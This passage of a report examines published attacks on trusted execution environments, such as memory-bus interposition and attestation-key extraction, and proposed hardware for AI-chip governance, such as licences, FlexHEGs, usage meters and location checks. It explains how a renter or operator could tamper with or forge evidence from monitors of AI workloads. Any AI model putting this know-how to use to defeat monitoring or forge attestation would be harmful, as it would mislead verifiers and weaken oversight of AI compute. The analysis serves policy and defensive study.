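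AMD said that no action was necessary for Milan because the extraction depends on an earlier attack, which uses a flaw already disclosed. That description of the attack is accurate, but AMD's protection against the old flaw was to let customers check the firmware version, and the extraction makes that check unreliable.

Chip makers mostly deny that physical attacks require a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because such attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is designed to resist. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel takes the same position, and they advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

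Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects this defence, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". AMD can reply that its technical documents have excluded physical attacks since 2020. The exclusion is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers or a dishonest administrator working remotely, but it removes much of an enclave's value for a customer who distrusts the company that owns the building.

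The boundary of AMD's threat model is also less fixed than its reply to TEE.fail suggests. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes another flaw that requires physical access to exploit and that AMD considers outside its threat model. AMD fixed it anyway, as an additional layer of defence, because a firmware update was enough.

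## Whom the attacks endanger, and the repairs proposed

An attack on a server helps only someone who can get at the server and gains from breaking its protection. In the running example, the provider can get at all 1,250 servers, while the renter can only log in to its virtual machines from abroad. A flaw can therefore expose the renter's model to the provider without helping the renter get around the provider's monitoring. If the renter or a foreign operator controls the machines, the same flaw can instead help the renter get around the monitoring.

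### Who holds the machine

*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, an administrator of the host, someone with physical access (such as a malicious cloud provider), and the chip's manufacturer or one of its suppliers. Chip makers promise protection against other customers and administrators, but not against physical attackers or a compromised supply chain.

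AMD and Intel exclude only some physical attacks from the protection they claim to offer, such as TEE.fail, in which somebody attaches equipment to the memory wires of a running server. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption protects against somebody who removes the memory modules and reads them later.

The table applies these threat models to three arrangements.

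| Arrangement | Who can use the published attacks | The renter's secrecy | Assurance against prohibited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider holds the machines and controls the hypervisor | The provider | The weaker claim | Fairly strong for the provider; an outside verifier must allow for a dishonest provider |
| The provider holds the machines, but the renter controls each whole machine remotely | The renter, for attacks through host software; the provider, for physical attacks | Better protected against software attacks, still exposed to physical ones | Weaker than on a virtual machine, because the renter controls the layer below the monitor |
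| A foreign operator holds the machines, and an outside verifier wants to check them | The operator, which is the party under scrutiny | Strong against the verifier, which has no access | The weaker claim |

A provider that runs the hypervisor has the access needed for all 13 attacks described earlier. Seven require only control of the host's software. The others require physical access, an attached device or the ability to divert a connection, all of which the provider has in its own building and the renter lacks.

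These attacks would therefore not help the renter remove an embedded monitor, though the renter might still find an ordinary bug in the monitor's code. The provider can also check for the monitor without relying on the chip's signature. ANSSI notes that the processor needs a program's initial code unencrypted to start it. The provider's hypervisor supplies that code, so the provider can calculate the measurement itself and see whether the agreed monitor was there at launch. An outside verifier cannot do this, and the provider and renter might both be lying to it.

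On bare metal, the renter controls the host's software. In the Fabricked and Staleus experiments, that software could read and change a confidential virtual machine. If the provider's monitor ran in such a machine, the renter could tamper with it. AMD has fixed both flaws, so the provider should install the updates before it hands over the servers. Bare-metal rental also makes some physical attacks harder for the provider. TEE.fail and DDRop require control of the host's software as well as physical access, and the provider would have to regain that control, perhaps through the server's management controller.

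In the third arrangement, the operator has unlimited time with the hardware and a reason to deceive the verifier. Cost would hardly deter it, since parts for one DDRop device per server, at the published price of $159, would total about $200,000, less than three hours' rent for the 10,000 chips. The operator's own secrets are safe from the verifier, which never touches the machines. If the operator rents the chips to someone else, that renter has the same reason to fear the operator as in the first arrangement, unless the two are working together.

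### Why a stolen key can harm both sides

A stolen attestation key can endanger both the renter's secrecy and the verifier's assurance, because a provider can use it to forge reports to the renter and the verifier. Someone outside the data centre who could divert the renter's connection could also use the key to impersonate one of the centre's servers.

The danger is greatest on Intel's processors. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that while Intel's signing keys are in use, they are in main memory, where a physical attack can reach them. TEE.fail, the attack by Chuang and colleagues, affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6.

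The attacks also harm an honest provider. Even if all its reports are true, an outside verifier that knows keys have leaked cannot tell them from forgeries, so the provider loses one way to prove it has followed the rules.

### The French agency's advice

ANSSI published its position on 1 October 2025, before most of the 13 attacks became public. It considered confidential computing "not secure enough to protect data integrity and confidentiality against a hostile administrator" who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advised customers who consider their provider untrusted or potentially hostile not to rely on the technology, and to switch to a provider they trust or use dedicated machines in a physically controlled place.

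ANSSI gives several reasons besides the long record of successful attacks. Customers of the large clouds could not check every stage of a confidential virtual machine's start-up. None of the processor platforms had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, a widely recognised security certification, and no suitable test profile existed for secure remote execution. The agency also concluded that the technology does not by itself meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French standard for secure clouds. That section covers protection from laws outside the European Union, a concern close to the renter's worry about foreign subpoenas.

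ANSSI still recommends turning the protection on because it makes attacks by other customers harder and stops an administrator from simply reading memory. A customer that must plan for active attacks from the host should check everything that runs in the protected area, release its keys only after that check, and install fixes for the latest known attacks. Ideally, it should run its own key service or use one independent of the provider, although the work can then stop if the data centre, the key service or the connection between them fails.

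Following this advice could make misuse monitoring harder. A renter that moves to dedicated machines and takes control of the hypervisor protects its secrets better but leaves the provider's monitor more exposed. If a Chinese renter moves to a data centre whose owner it trusts, the US government may trust that owner less. The outside verifier would then face the third arrangement, where its assurance is weakest.

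### Proof that a machine stands in a known data centre

Ordinary attestation identifies a machine's software and chip but not the building it is in. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues propose adding evidence that the machine is in a known cloud company's data centre, where they assume physical attacks will not happen. They call this evidence a Proof of Cloud.

It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes of the software a server starts with and can sign the record. A virtual TPM does the same for a single virtual machine. In the bare-metal version, the process works roughly like this:

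1. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own servers.
2. When a server starts, its TPM records the firmware and hypervisor. The virtual TPM's signing key works only if that record is as expected.
3. The virtual TPM and Intel's processor separately record how the confidential virtual machine starts.
4. Software inside the virtual machine links the two sets of evidence. The checker verifies Intel's signature and the cloud company's, and confirms that the records agree.

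The link is meant to stop an operator from combining a report from a machine in its own workshop with TPM evidence from a real data centre. Rezabek and colleagues proved in a formal model that their protocol prevents this even if the host's software is malicious. The bare-metal version also lets a customer check which hypervisor is running. If the link to the TPM fails, ordinary attestation still protects the customer.

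The method requires trusting the cloud company as a neutral third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that such a company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by physically attacking its own servers. This is persuasive for a bank's customers who want to know that the bank uses a reputable cloud, but much less so for a renter who fears that an intelligence service will secretly compel the provider. A secret order may never damage the provider's reputation.

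An outside verifier could use the method to accept reports only from companies it trusts. A foreign operator that certified its own TPMs would gain nothing from the method. Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Intel machines in Google's cloud, and AMD's current technology lacks the additional registers the prototype needs. Sakurai reports that obtaining a signed record takes about 550 milliseconds from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one, a small delay if it happens once per connection.

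### An organisation's endorsement of its own chips

Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, suggested a simpler approach in which cloud companies publish a list of the unique identifiers of the Intel processors in their data centres. A customer could compare the identifier in an attestation report with the list. A company running a service could avoid revealing which cloud it uses by giving its users a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that its processor is on an approved list without identifying the processor.

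TEE Anchor turns such a list into a set of certificates:

1. The organisation that manages a machine extracts the processor's identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
3. A customer checks the machine's attestation report in the usual way.
4. The customer then checks the organisation's certificate and confirms that both identifiers match.

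Sakurai's threat model resembles the third arrangement. The attacker owns a machine, can extract its attestation key, and wants a distant customer to believe that the machine belongs to a trusted organisation. A forged report does not help the attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the attacker's processor, which the organisation never endorsed.

Several related schemes differ in who vouches for the machine:

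| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's keys for cloud companies | AMD, which keeps a separate secret for each registered cloud company | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel |
| Proof of Cloud | The cloud company, through its TPMs | Intel so far |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Intel, AMD and Arm |

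Checking a TEE Anchor certificate added about 5 milliseconds to attestation on Intel hardware. For Arm, Sakurai used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

The endorsement also limits what someone can do with one stolen key. A renter that checks identifiers would notice if a hall of machines all reported the same processor identifier. The provider would therefore need a key from each machine it wanted to impersonate, which is possible but much more work.

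Sakurai argues that endorsements can also reduce the harm from redirected connections. An attacker might still send the renter to a different server running the same software, but only to one belonging to the endorsed organisation. This is enough only if the organisation protects all its servers equally well.

TEE Anchor does not protect against attackers who can physically reach the endorsed machines, whether through poor security or tampering before delivery. So if the provider endorses its own servers, the renter gets better protection from outsiders but none from the provider. A stolen key from an endorsed processor would also pass every check until the organisation withdrew its certificate.

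### Guarded and jointly inspected sites

Both methods move the problem from the chip to the building, so somebody still has to make sure nobody there tampers with the servers. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues mention an outside body that certifies the site and its hardware, with sensors to detect anyone opening the machines. They cite Apple's private AI servers as an example. The customer has to trust the certifier and whoever responds to the sensors.

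For parties that distrust each other, the closest existing model is the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that keep a shared public register. Each entry links a processor's identifier to a physical location, and members can add entries but cannot rewrite old ones without detection. According to Sakurai, registration can require in-person witnessing of the machine by members, tamper-evident radio tags, or the TPM evidence described above. A majority of members must approve each new entry.

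In the running example, a similar group could include people chosen by the renter, the provider and the licensing state. None of them could add a false entry alone. But under majority voting, the provider and the state could together outvote the renter, so the three might prefer to require unanimity. Each could then veto any replacement server, which could become a problem in the middle of a training run.

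Inspection also has to be continuous. Installing a DDRop device takes only one brief visit, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that a server is still clean a month later. Inspectors would have to examine servers on arrival, in case somebody altered them during delivery, and then seal them. Data-centre staff regularly open servers to replace broken parts, so each repair would need a witness or a fresh inspection.

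A jointly guarded site is the only measure available with today's processors that directly addresses physical attacks in all three arrangements. It can protect the renter from the provider's technicians and the verifier from a dishonest operator. It does not stop attacks through the hypervisor, and it requires a foreign government to accept inspectors in a commercial data centre.

### Withdrawing stolen keys

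Chip makers can revoke the certificate for a compromised key, so that customers reject reports signed with it. They can also require newer firmware. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which Intel adds updated components to the set that attestation accepts, and everyone involved has to install them.

New firmware restores trust only if it removes the flaw. With TEE.fail, an attacker can repeat the attack after the update and extract the new key. No update helps once an attacker has a Milan chip's root secret. In such cases, the only remedies are to revoke the individual chip's identity or refuse the whole processor model.

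They also have to know about the theft, and the thief has good reason to use the key sparingly. The same processor appearing in two places at once would be a warning sign, but a customer who sees only its own reports might miss it. A shared record of which processors had signed reports, and when, would make these duplicates easier to find, but it would also let competitors see when the renter was using its machines.

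The chip maker may take time to act after someone discovers a key theft, so Sakurai lets an organisation revoke its own endorsement without waiting for Intel or AMD. Checking the organisation's revocation list took less than a millisecond in the tests. Revocation helps the renter only if the organisation is honest, because a provider that stole the key itself would not revoke its endorsement.

Revocation cannot undo earlier damage. If the renter has already released its model, the provider can keep the copy. An outside verifier has to reconsider every report signed with the key since the theft. It may not know when the theft happened, so if the key was vulnerable for six months, all the evidence about that server from that period may be worthless.

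### Memory encryption that does not repeat

The repairs so far try to keep attackers away from the memory wires or limit what they can do with a stolen key. Changing the encryption would make the wires themselves less useful. Current server processors encrypt memory roughly like this:

encrypted data = encrypt(key, address, data)

TEE.fail exploits the repetition that this produces. Adding a value that changes with every write would prevent it:

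encrypted data = encrypt(key, address, write number, data)

The processor would also need a protected record of the latest write number for each piece of memory, so that it could detect when somebody had put back an old copy or, as in DDRop, dropped a new one. Intel's original SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it slowed performance. The record takes up space and adds work to every memory access, which matters much more for a server's terabyte of memory than for the small area SGX protected on a personal computer.

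Better encryption of this kind would let the renter rely less on the people in the building and the outside verifier rely less on the operator, though both would still have to trust the chip maker. The encryption would not stop attacks through the hypervisor, such as SKYFALL, and more invasive physical attacks on the processor might still be possible.

Because the encryption is built into the hardware, the provider would have to replace every host processor in the 1,250 rented servers, and probably the servers too. Sakurai considered it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for such a fix.

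### Intel's move away from SGX

Intel announced on 9 October 2026 that its forthcoming Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to support SGX, its older technology for protecting parts of a program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The company will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.

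Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, explains that SGX requires developers to split their programs and adapt the protected part, while TDX can run existing software with few changes. TDX's protected area is larger, however, because a confidential virtual machine contains a complete operating system, so a reviewer has far more code to examine than in a small SGX program. Companies that use SGX to verify one component will have to redesign their systems, and Intel has published guidance for the move.

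The renter already planned to use virtual machines, so it would not have to change its software. But TDX still relies on SGX, because Intel currently uses two SGX programs to sign and certify TDX reports, as Rezabek and colleagues describe. Processors without SGX will presumably need another way to do this. If Intel kept the new signing key inside the processor instead of in main memory, somebody watching the memory wires could no longer extract it as the TEE.fail researchers did. The renter's own data would still pass over those wires.

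Antipov also reports that Intel is developing TDX Connect, which extends the protected area to attached devices such as AI chips, and is working with Nvidia to coordinate protection across both companies' processors. Intel plans to improve attestation and add post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Someone with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a chip maker's secret signing key from its public key, then certify false attestation keys for any number of machines.

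For attestation, the move will require new signature algorithms throughout the certificate chain, from Intel's root key to the individual processor, and verification software that accepts them. It would protect against someone who calculates a key, but not against someone who steals one from a server's memory.

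## Chip designs proposed for AI governance, and who would hold their keys

Chip makers built today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) for cloud customers who wanted privacy, not for governments that want proof of how others use AI chips. Several groups have proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms that would provide such proof or limit what a chip can do. Some of these mechanisms would reuse the confidential-computing features in Nvidia's chips, while others need new circuits. All of them depend on keys, and a foreign renter will want to know who holds them.

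### Proofs and licences

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes two functions for data-centre AI chips. The first is verification, which lets users prove claims about their work, such as how much computation a training run took, without handing over their data. A TEE produces the proof. The second is an operating licence, enforced by a security module that stops the chip from working without a licence key. The chip's maker or a regulator renews the key periodically. A regulator could let the licence lapse if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a legally required verification.

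The module would also block a chip with outdated firmware. This would help the renter, which currently relies on the provider to install security fixes.

CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these features are not normally designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It suggests starting with firmware licences on exported chips, then making chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves permanent traces, and later making them fully tamper-proof. Tamper-evident chips could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

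The same year, the research institute RAND described a more specific licence, which it calls offline licensing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a chip with an expired licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a comparable product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a processor. If the renter's 10,000 chips all fell to 1%, they would still do as much work as 100 chips at full speed, which in Gloria Z's example was enough to reach the proposed treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations in 116 days. An expired licence would therefore prevent a leading training run but not everything a strict treaty might prohibit.

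RAND also describes a "fixed set", in which chips can exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. This would limit the size of a training cluster and reveal almost nothing about the renter's work. But training methods increasingly work over slow connections. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading the licence check across thousands of small circuits on each chip, because an attacker might defeat a firmware check at a single point. Each circuit would work roughly as follows:

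1. It generates a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
2. The licensing authority signs a new licence, which grants a certain amount of use.
3. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built permanently into the chip.
4. As the chip works, it uses up the allowance. At zero, the circuit shuts off a piece of logic that the chip needs, and the chip stops working properly.

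The design's 10,000 circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 too few once designers add protection against side channels and sudden voltage changes. Nobody has manufactured the design. The renter would reveal to the licensing authority roughly how much computing it uses but not what it computes.

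### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would go further by checking the work itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read it, encrypt it and sign claims about it.

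Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records into a single claim, such as that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without the renter having to reveal the exact number. As with an embedded monitor, something inside the protected area reads the work, but only the agreed result comes out.

If somebody tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the chip's secrets, including the key that signs its claims. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers want to keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

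Governments could use FlexHEGs only to verify claims, or they could also have the guarantee processor enforce rules, for example by refusing training runs above a set size. The processor might require new firmware every three months and block the chip if the owner does not install it. These updates would let governments change the rules without replacing the hardware.

Like any other monitor, a FlexHEG could not tell whether somebody looking for security holes means to repair or exploit them.

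In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had manufactured a FlexHEG or tested one against physical attacks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) set a goal of deployment by 2027, in time for major data-centre construction. An early version might use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. The renter's 1,250 servers could more plausibly receive that version than new chips.

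### Usage meters

A usage meter counts every operation a chip performs. It could help with completeness, because it would count work in an undeclared virtual machine. Suppose the meters on the 10,000 chips recorded 1.00 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, while the declared jobs added up to 0.99 × 10²⁵. The provider would know that 10²³ operations were unexplained, without seeing any code.

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can reach them through the firmware, so they are weak evidence when someone may be trying to deceive the person checking them. A trustworthy meter would need protected counters and a signing key that nobody could extract. It would also need to report only occasional totals, since detailed counts can expose secrets.

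### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs its answer with its own key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. Slow equipment and indirect cables make a chip seem farther away than it is, and each 0.1 milliseconds of delay adds 15 kilometres to the estimate.

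A network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to one estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the method as feasible but says its shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends following up suspicious results with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the method's best-case accuracy at about 20 miles. At that accuracy, the method might not distinguish a data centre in Johor from one across the strait in Singapore.

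Location checks are the closest of these mechanisms to widespread use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

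These checks can expose smuggled chips, but they don't show who is using a chip or for what. Rented chips that are lawfully in Malaysia will pass every check even if a customer in Shenzhen is using them for something prohibited.

### How ready the designs are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. "Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

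| Design | What it would prove or limit | What the renter would reveal | Protection it relies on | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload attestation by TEE | Claims about the program, data or amount of computing | The agreed claim | Today's TEEs, strengthened against physical attack | Requires R&D |
| Offline licence | Whether the chip may run at full speed | Little beyond its need for a licence | A licence check that nobody can alter | Requires R&D |
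| Embedded off-switches | How much the chip may be used | Rough amount of use | Thousands of separate circuits, with no enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Fixed set | How many chips can work closely together | Size of the group | A network limit that nobody can bypass | Speculative on the chip; near-term with outside equipment |
| FlexHEG | Detailed claims, and optional rules | The agreed claim | An enclosure that resists even states | Requires R&D |
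| Usage meter | Total operations | The total | Protected counters and signing key | Requires R&D |
| Location check | That the chip is near a certain place | Approximate location | A signing key that stays in the chip | Near-term in software; R&D for stronger hardware |

The rating for workload attestation matters most here because the embedded monitor depends on it. The taxonomy rates it lower than ordinary commercial attestation, which it considers near-term, partly because Nvidia's confidential mode did not support work across several AI chips, according to a source dated April 2025. Asad and Grunseid have since run protected training on eight Blackwell chips, and researchers have built monitors such as KNOX that work on a single chip. The rating is therefore too pessimistic for one server with a cooperative user, but it is reasonable for 1,250 servers with a hostile user, since nobody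 has shown that protected training works at that scale and physical attacks remain unsolved.

All the ratings are the judgement of one researcher, Samar Ansari, based on published work. Ansari considers workload attestation a strong fit for a country regulating its own companies, but leaves it out of the core tools for verifying an international treaty. Most of those core tools, including meters and FlexHEGs, still require R&D, but physical inspection is already possible.

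### How the designs would fare against the published attacks

CNAS's form of verification relies on the same kind of TEE that researchers have repeatedly broken. A forged attestation report could contain a false claim about training just as easily as a false measurement. Location checks that rely on the H100's TEE to sign responses would have a related weakness. Someone who extracted the key from a smuggled chip could put the key in a machine near the chip's expected location and use that machine to respond.

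A FlexHEG's sealed enclosure would block access to the wires between a processor and its memory, which TEE.fail and DDRop both needed. But those attacks targeted the host processor, so an enclosure that held only the AI chip would leave the host's memory exposed, and the renter would have to keep unencrypted secrets out of it. Sealing the whole server would protect that memory but make repairs harder. An enclosure also would not stop software-only attacks, which have worked through connections and settings that a normal server needs.

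Licences have the advantage that a chip can check their signatures with a public key, so only the licensing authority needs the secret key. Someone who took a chip apart and learned everything in it would still be unable to issue licences for other chips. They could try to disable the check on that chip, but editing chips one by one is expensive, even for a state. A design flaw would be much more damaging because attackers could exploit it on every chip of that model, and theft of the authority's secret key could unlock all of them.

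Meters could still be useful if a few chips were compromised, because a false meter cannot make its chip faster. An H100 can do about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations on 16-bit numbers in 30 days. If the verifier were confident that no more than 10 meters were false, at most 2.6 × 10²² operations could go unreported in that time. This limit holds only if the verifier knows that each report comes from a different real chip. One stolen key that could sign for any number of chips would remove it.

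Ansari argues that hardware can be useful without being tamper-proof. Defeating it should cost companies and criminal groups more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave evidence. When the attacker is a state, Ansari worries less about individual chips than about the supply chain, where somebody could insert a hidden weakness into an entire production run.

### What the holder of each key could do

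| Key | Power of its holder | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying key | Vouch for a false attestation key, and through it for any report | The chip maker, as today |
| Firmware-signing key | Authorise new software for the chip's security functions | The chip maker, as today |
| Licensing key | Keep chips working or let them stop | A maker or regulator under CNAS's proposal; possibly several governments with a FlexHEG |

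The certifying key is the most important for privacy. Gloria Z explains that whoever can certify hardware keys could in principle produce valid reports with any contents, without having the chip. The maker, or a government that compelled it, could therefore do everything a thief with a stolen attestation key can. A stronger enclosure would not prevent this, because the false report need not come from an enclosed machine.

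The renter and the outside verifier may therefore view the same maker very differently. The US government can inspect Nvidia and compel it to answer questions, so it has some reason to trust a report that Nvidia certifies. That same legal power gives a Chinese renter reason to be suspicious of the report. The positions would be reversed if a Chinese company made the chips. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on makers headquartered in one country. Using an AMD or Intel processor with Nvidia's AI chips divides the keys between two companies, but both are American.

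### The dispute over backdoors in Nvidia's chips

This suspicion became public on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The H20 is a less powerful AI chip made for the Chinese market, and a backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a device. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature, but it published no technical evidence.

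Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anybody access or control them remotely. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against adding backdoors or kill switches, saying hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

The accusation remains unproven, and outsiders cannot fully check the denial. Gu and colleagues, for example, could not determine the purpose of every control register they could read in an H100. That is normal for a closed design and is not evidence of a backdoor. But a renter could not use attestation to rule one out, because a chip with a backdoor in its circuits could still run approved firmware and produce a valid report.

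Chinese companies were still trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad in November 2026, so they apparently accept the risk for at least some of their work. A state that wanted to protect military secrets might not accept it.

### The US chip-security bills

Two months before the summons, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act to prevent smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would require exported AI chips, within a year of the bill becoming law, to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. Rehman objects that the bill does not require inspections to be a surprise, so a smuggler could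 prepare for them.

A location check could satisfy the bill's definition, which does not require an off-switch or a report on the chip's workload. Such a check would help count chips but would not show what a renter does with them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's 30 November announcement about Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for software.

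By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and none of the three bills had become law. Beijing had denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

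Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, could affect the renter more directly. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Faisal reports that it also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. If Congress prohibits such rentals without exceptions, proving that the work is harmless will not help the renter.

### Open designs, several signers and joint inspection

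Publishing a chip's design would let experts from every side look for backdoors. This has gone furthest with small security components, for which OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square have produced open designs. Gloria Z notes that some such designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests OpenTitan or Caliptra as a starting point for the guarantee processor. The AI chip beside it would probably remain closed, because publishing Nvidia's full design would expose the company's most valuable secrets. The proposal does, however, encourage companies to publish the designs of their existing security processors.

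An open design also does not show that the factory followed it. To check this, the FlexHEG proposal suggests that experts from rival countries review each design decision and take apart a random sample of finished chips. If every chip had a backdoor, a single sample would contain it, but it would be hard to recognise among billions of transistors. If somebody had altered only a few chips, inspectors would probably need to destroy many to find an altered one.

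Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture. They recommend combining several, concentrating on the most critical chips, and using neutral third parties to check factories without exposing trade secrets. Chip makers would have to admit these inspectors to some of the most secretive factories in the world.

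Dividing the keys would reduce the power of any one company or government. For example, a verifier could accept only reports certified by two makers in rival countries, so that neither maker could get a false report accepted on its own. Changes to FlexHEG's rules could require signatures from several states, or a large majority. The cryptography for such signatures exists, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype that controls training runs this way and rates the idea as speculative.

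The voting rule for licences would determine which governments could stop the renter's chips or keep them running. If every government had to sign each renewal, any one of them could stop the chips by not signing. If a licence lapsed only when every government agreed, the renter's own government could keep the chips running after a violation. A majority rule avoids both problems but lets an alliance outvote its rival. Requiring several signatures does not help if a flaw in the chip lets an attacker skip the signature check.

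Existing chips also use long-lived cryptography. If the public keys or signature method are fixed in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip when that method becomes unsafe. This is a particular concern for the embedded off-switches, whose published design uses a signature method that a powerful quantum computer could break.

### The case for and against

A chip that can prove limited claims could be the better option for a renter facing a complete ban. CNAS argues that such hardware would let the United States replace broad export controls with rules aimed at particular users and uses. It suggests promising chip makers access to certain markets if they add the required security features. The renter would give up some control but might keep access to the 10,000 chips.

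Rival states could also benefit, because they might agree to limits on AI if hardware could verify compliance without exposing military or commercial secrets. It is hard to find a human inspector whom both would trust that much. In a simple model accompanying the FlexHEG proposal, an agreement could last if inspectors detected a violation early enough that the violator had at most a 75% chance of winning the race for AI dominance. The states would also have to put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and not see victory as vastly better than the existing balance of power. These conditions depend mostly on what leaders believe, which hardware cannot verify.

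The most serious objection is that these designs could give a few governments broad control over computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* itself warns that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". A government could withhold licences from a political opponent or a country it wanted to pressure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that large AI companies might influence the rules to exclude competitors, and that countries without a chip industry would have little say. Attackers who obtained the licensing key could threaten to shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the chips.

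The FlexHEG proposal's main safeguards are to require approval from several major states or to leave out enforcement. The proposal argues that chips which only verify claims would give states no new coercive power. This is true of the hardware itself, but less true of how it is likely to be used. Once a chip can easily prove what it has done, a government can make that proof a condition of buying or renting one. The renter could refuse, as it could refuse an intrusive monitor, but it would then lose access to the chips.

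Ansari warns against laws that assume these mechanisms already work, because such laws would be unenforceable. By one estimate, development could take up to four years, and it could take another four for enough new chips to reach data centres. Ansari projects that the leverage to impose such designs will weaken between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and training needs fewer of them in one place. Even after a successful agreement, any state that can make its own AI chips could resume making them without the controls.
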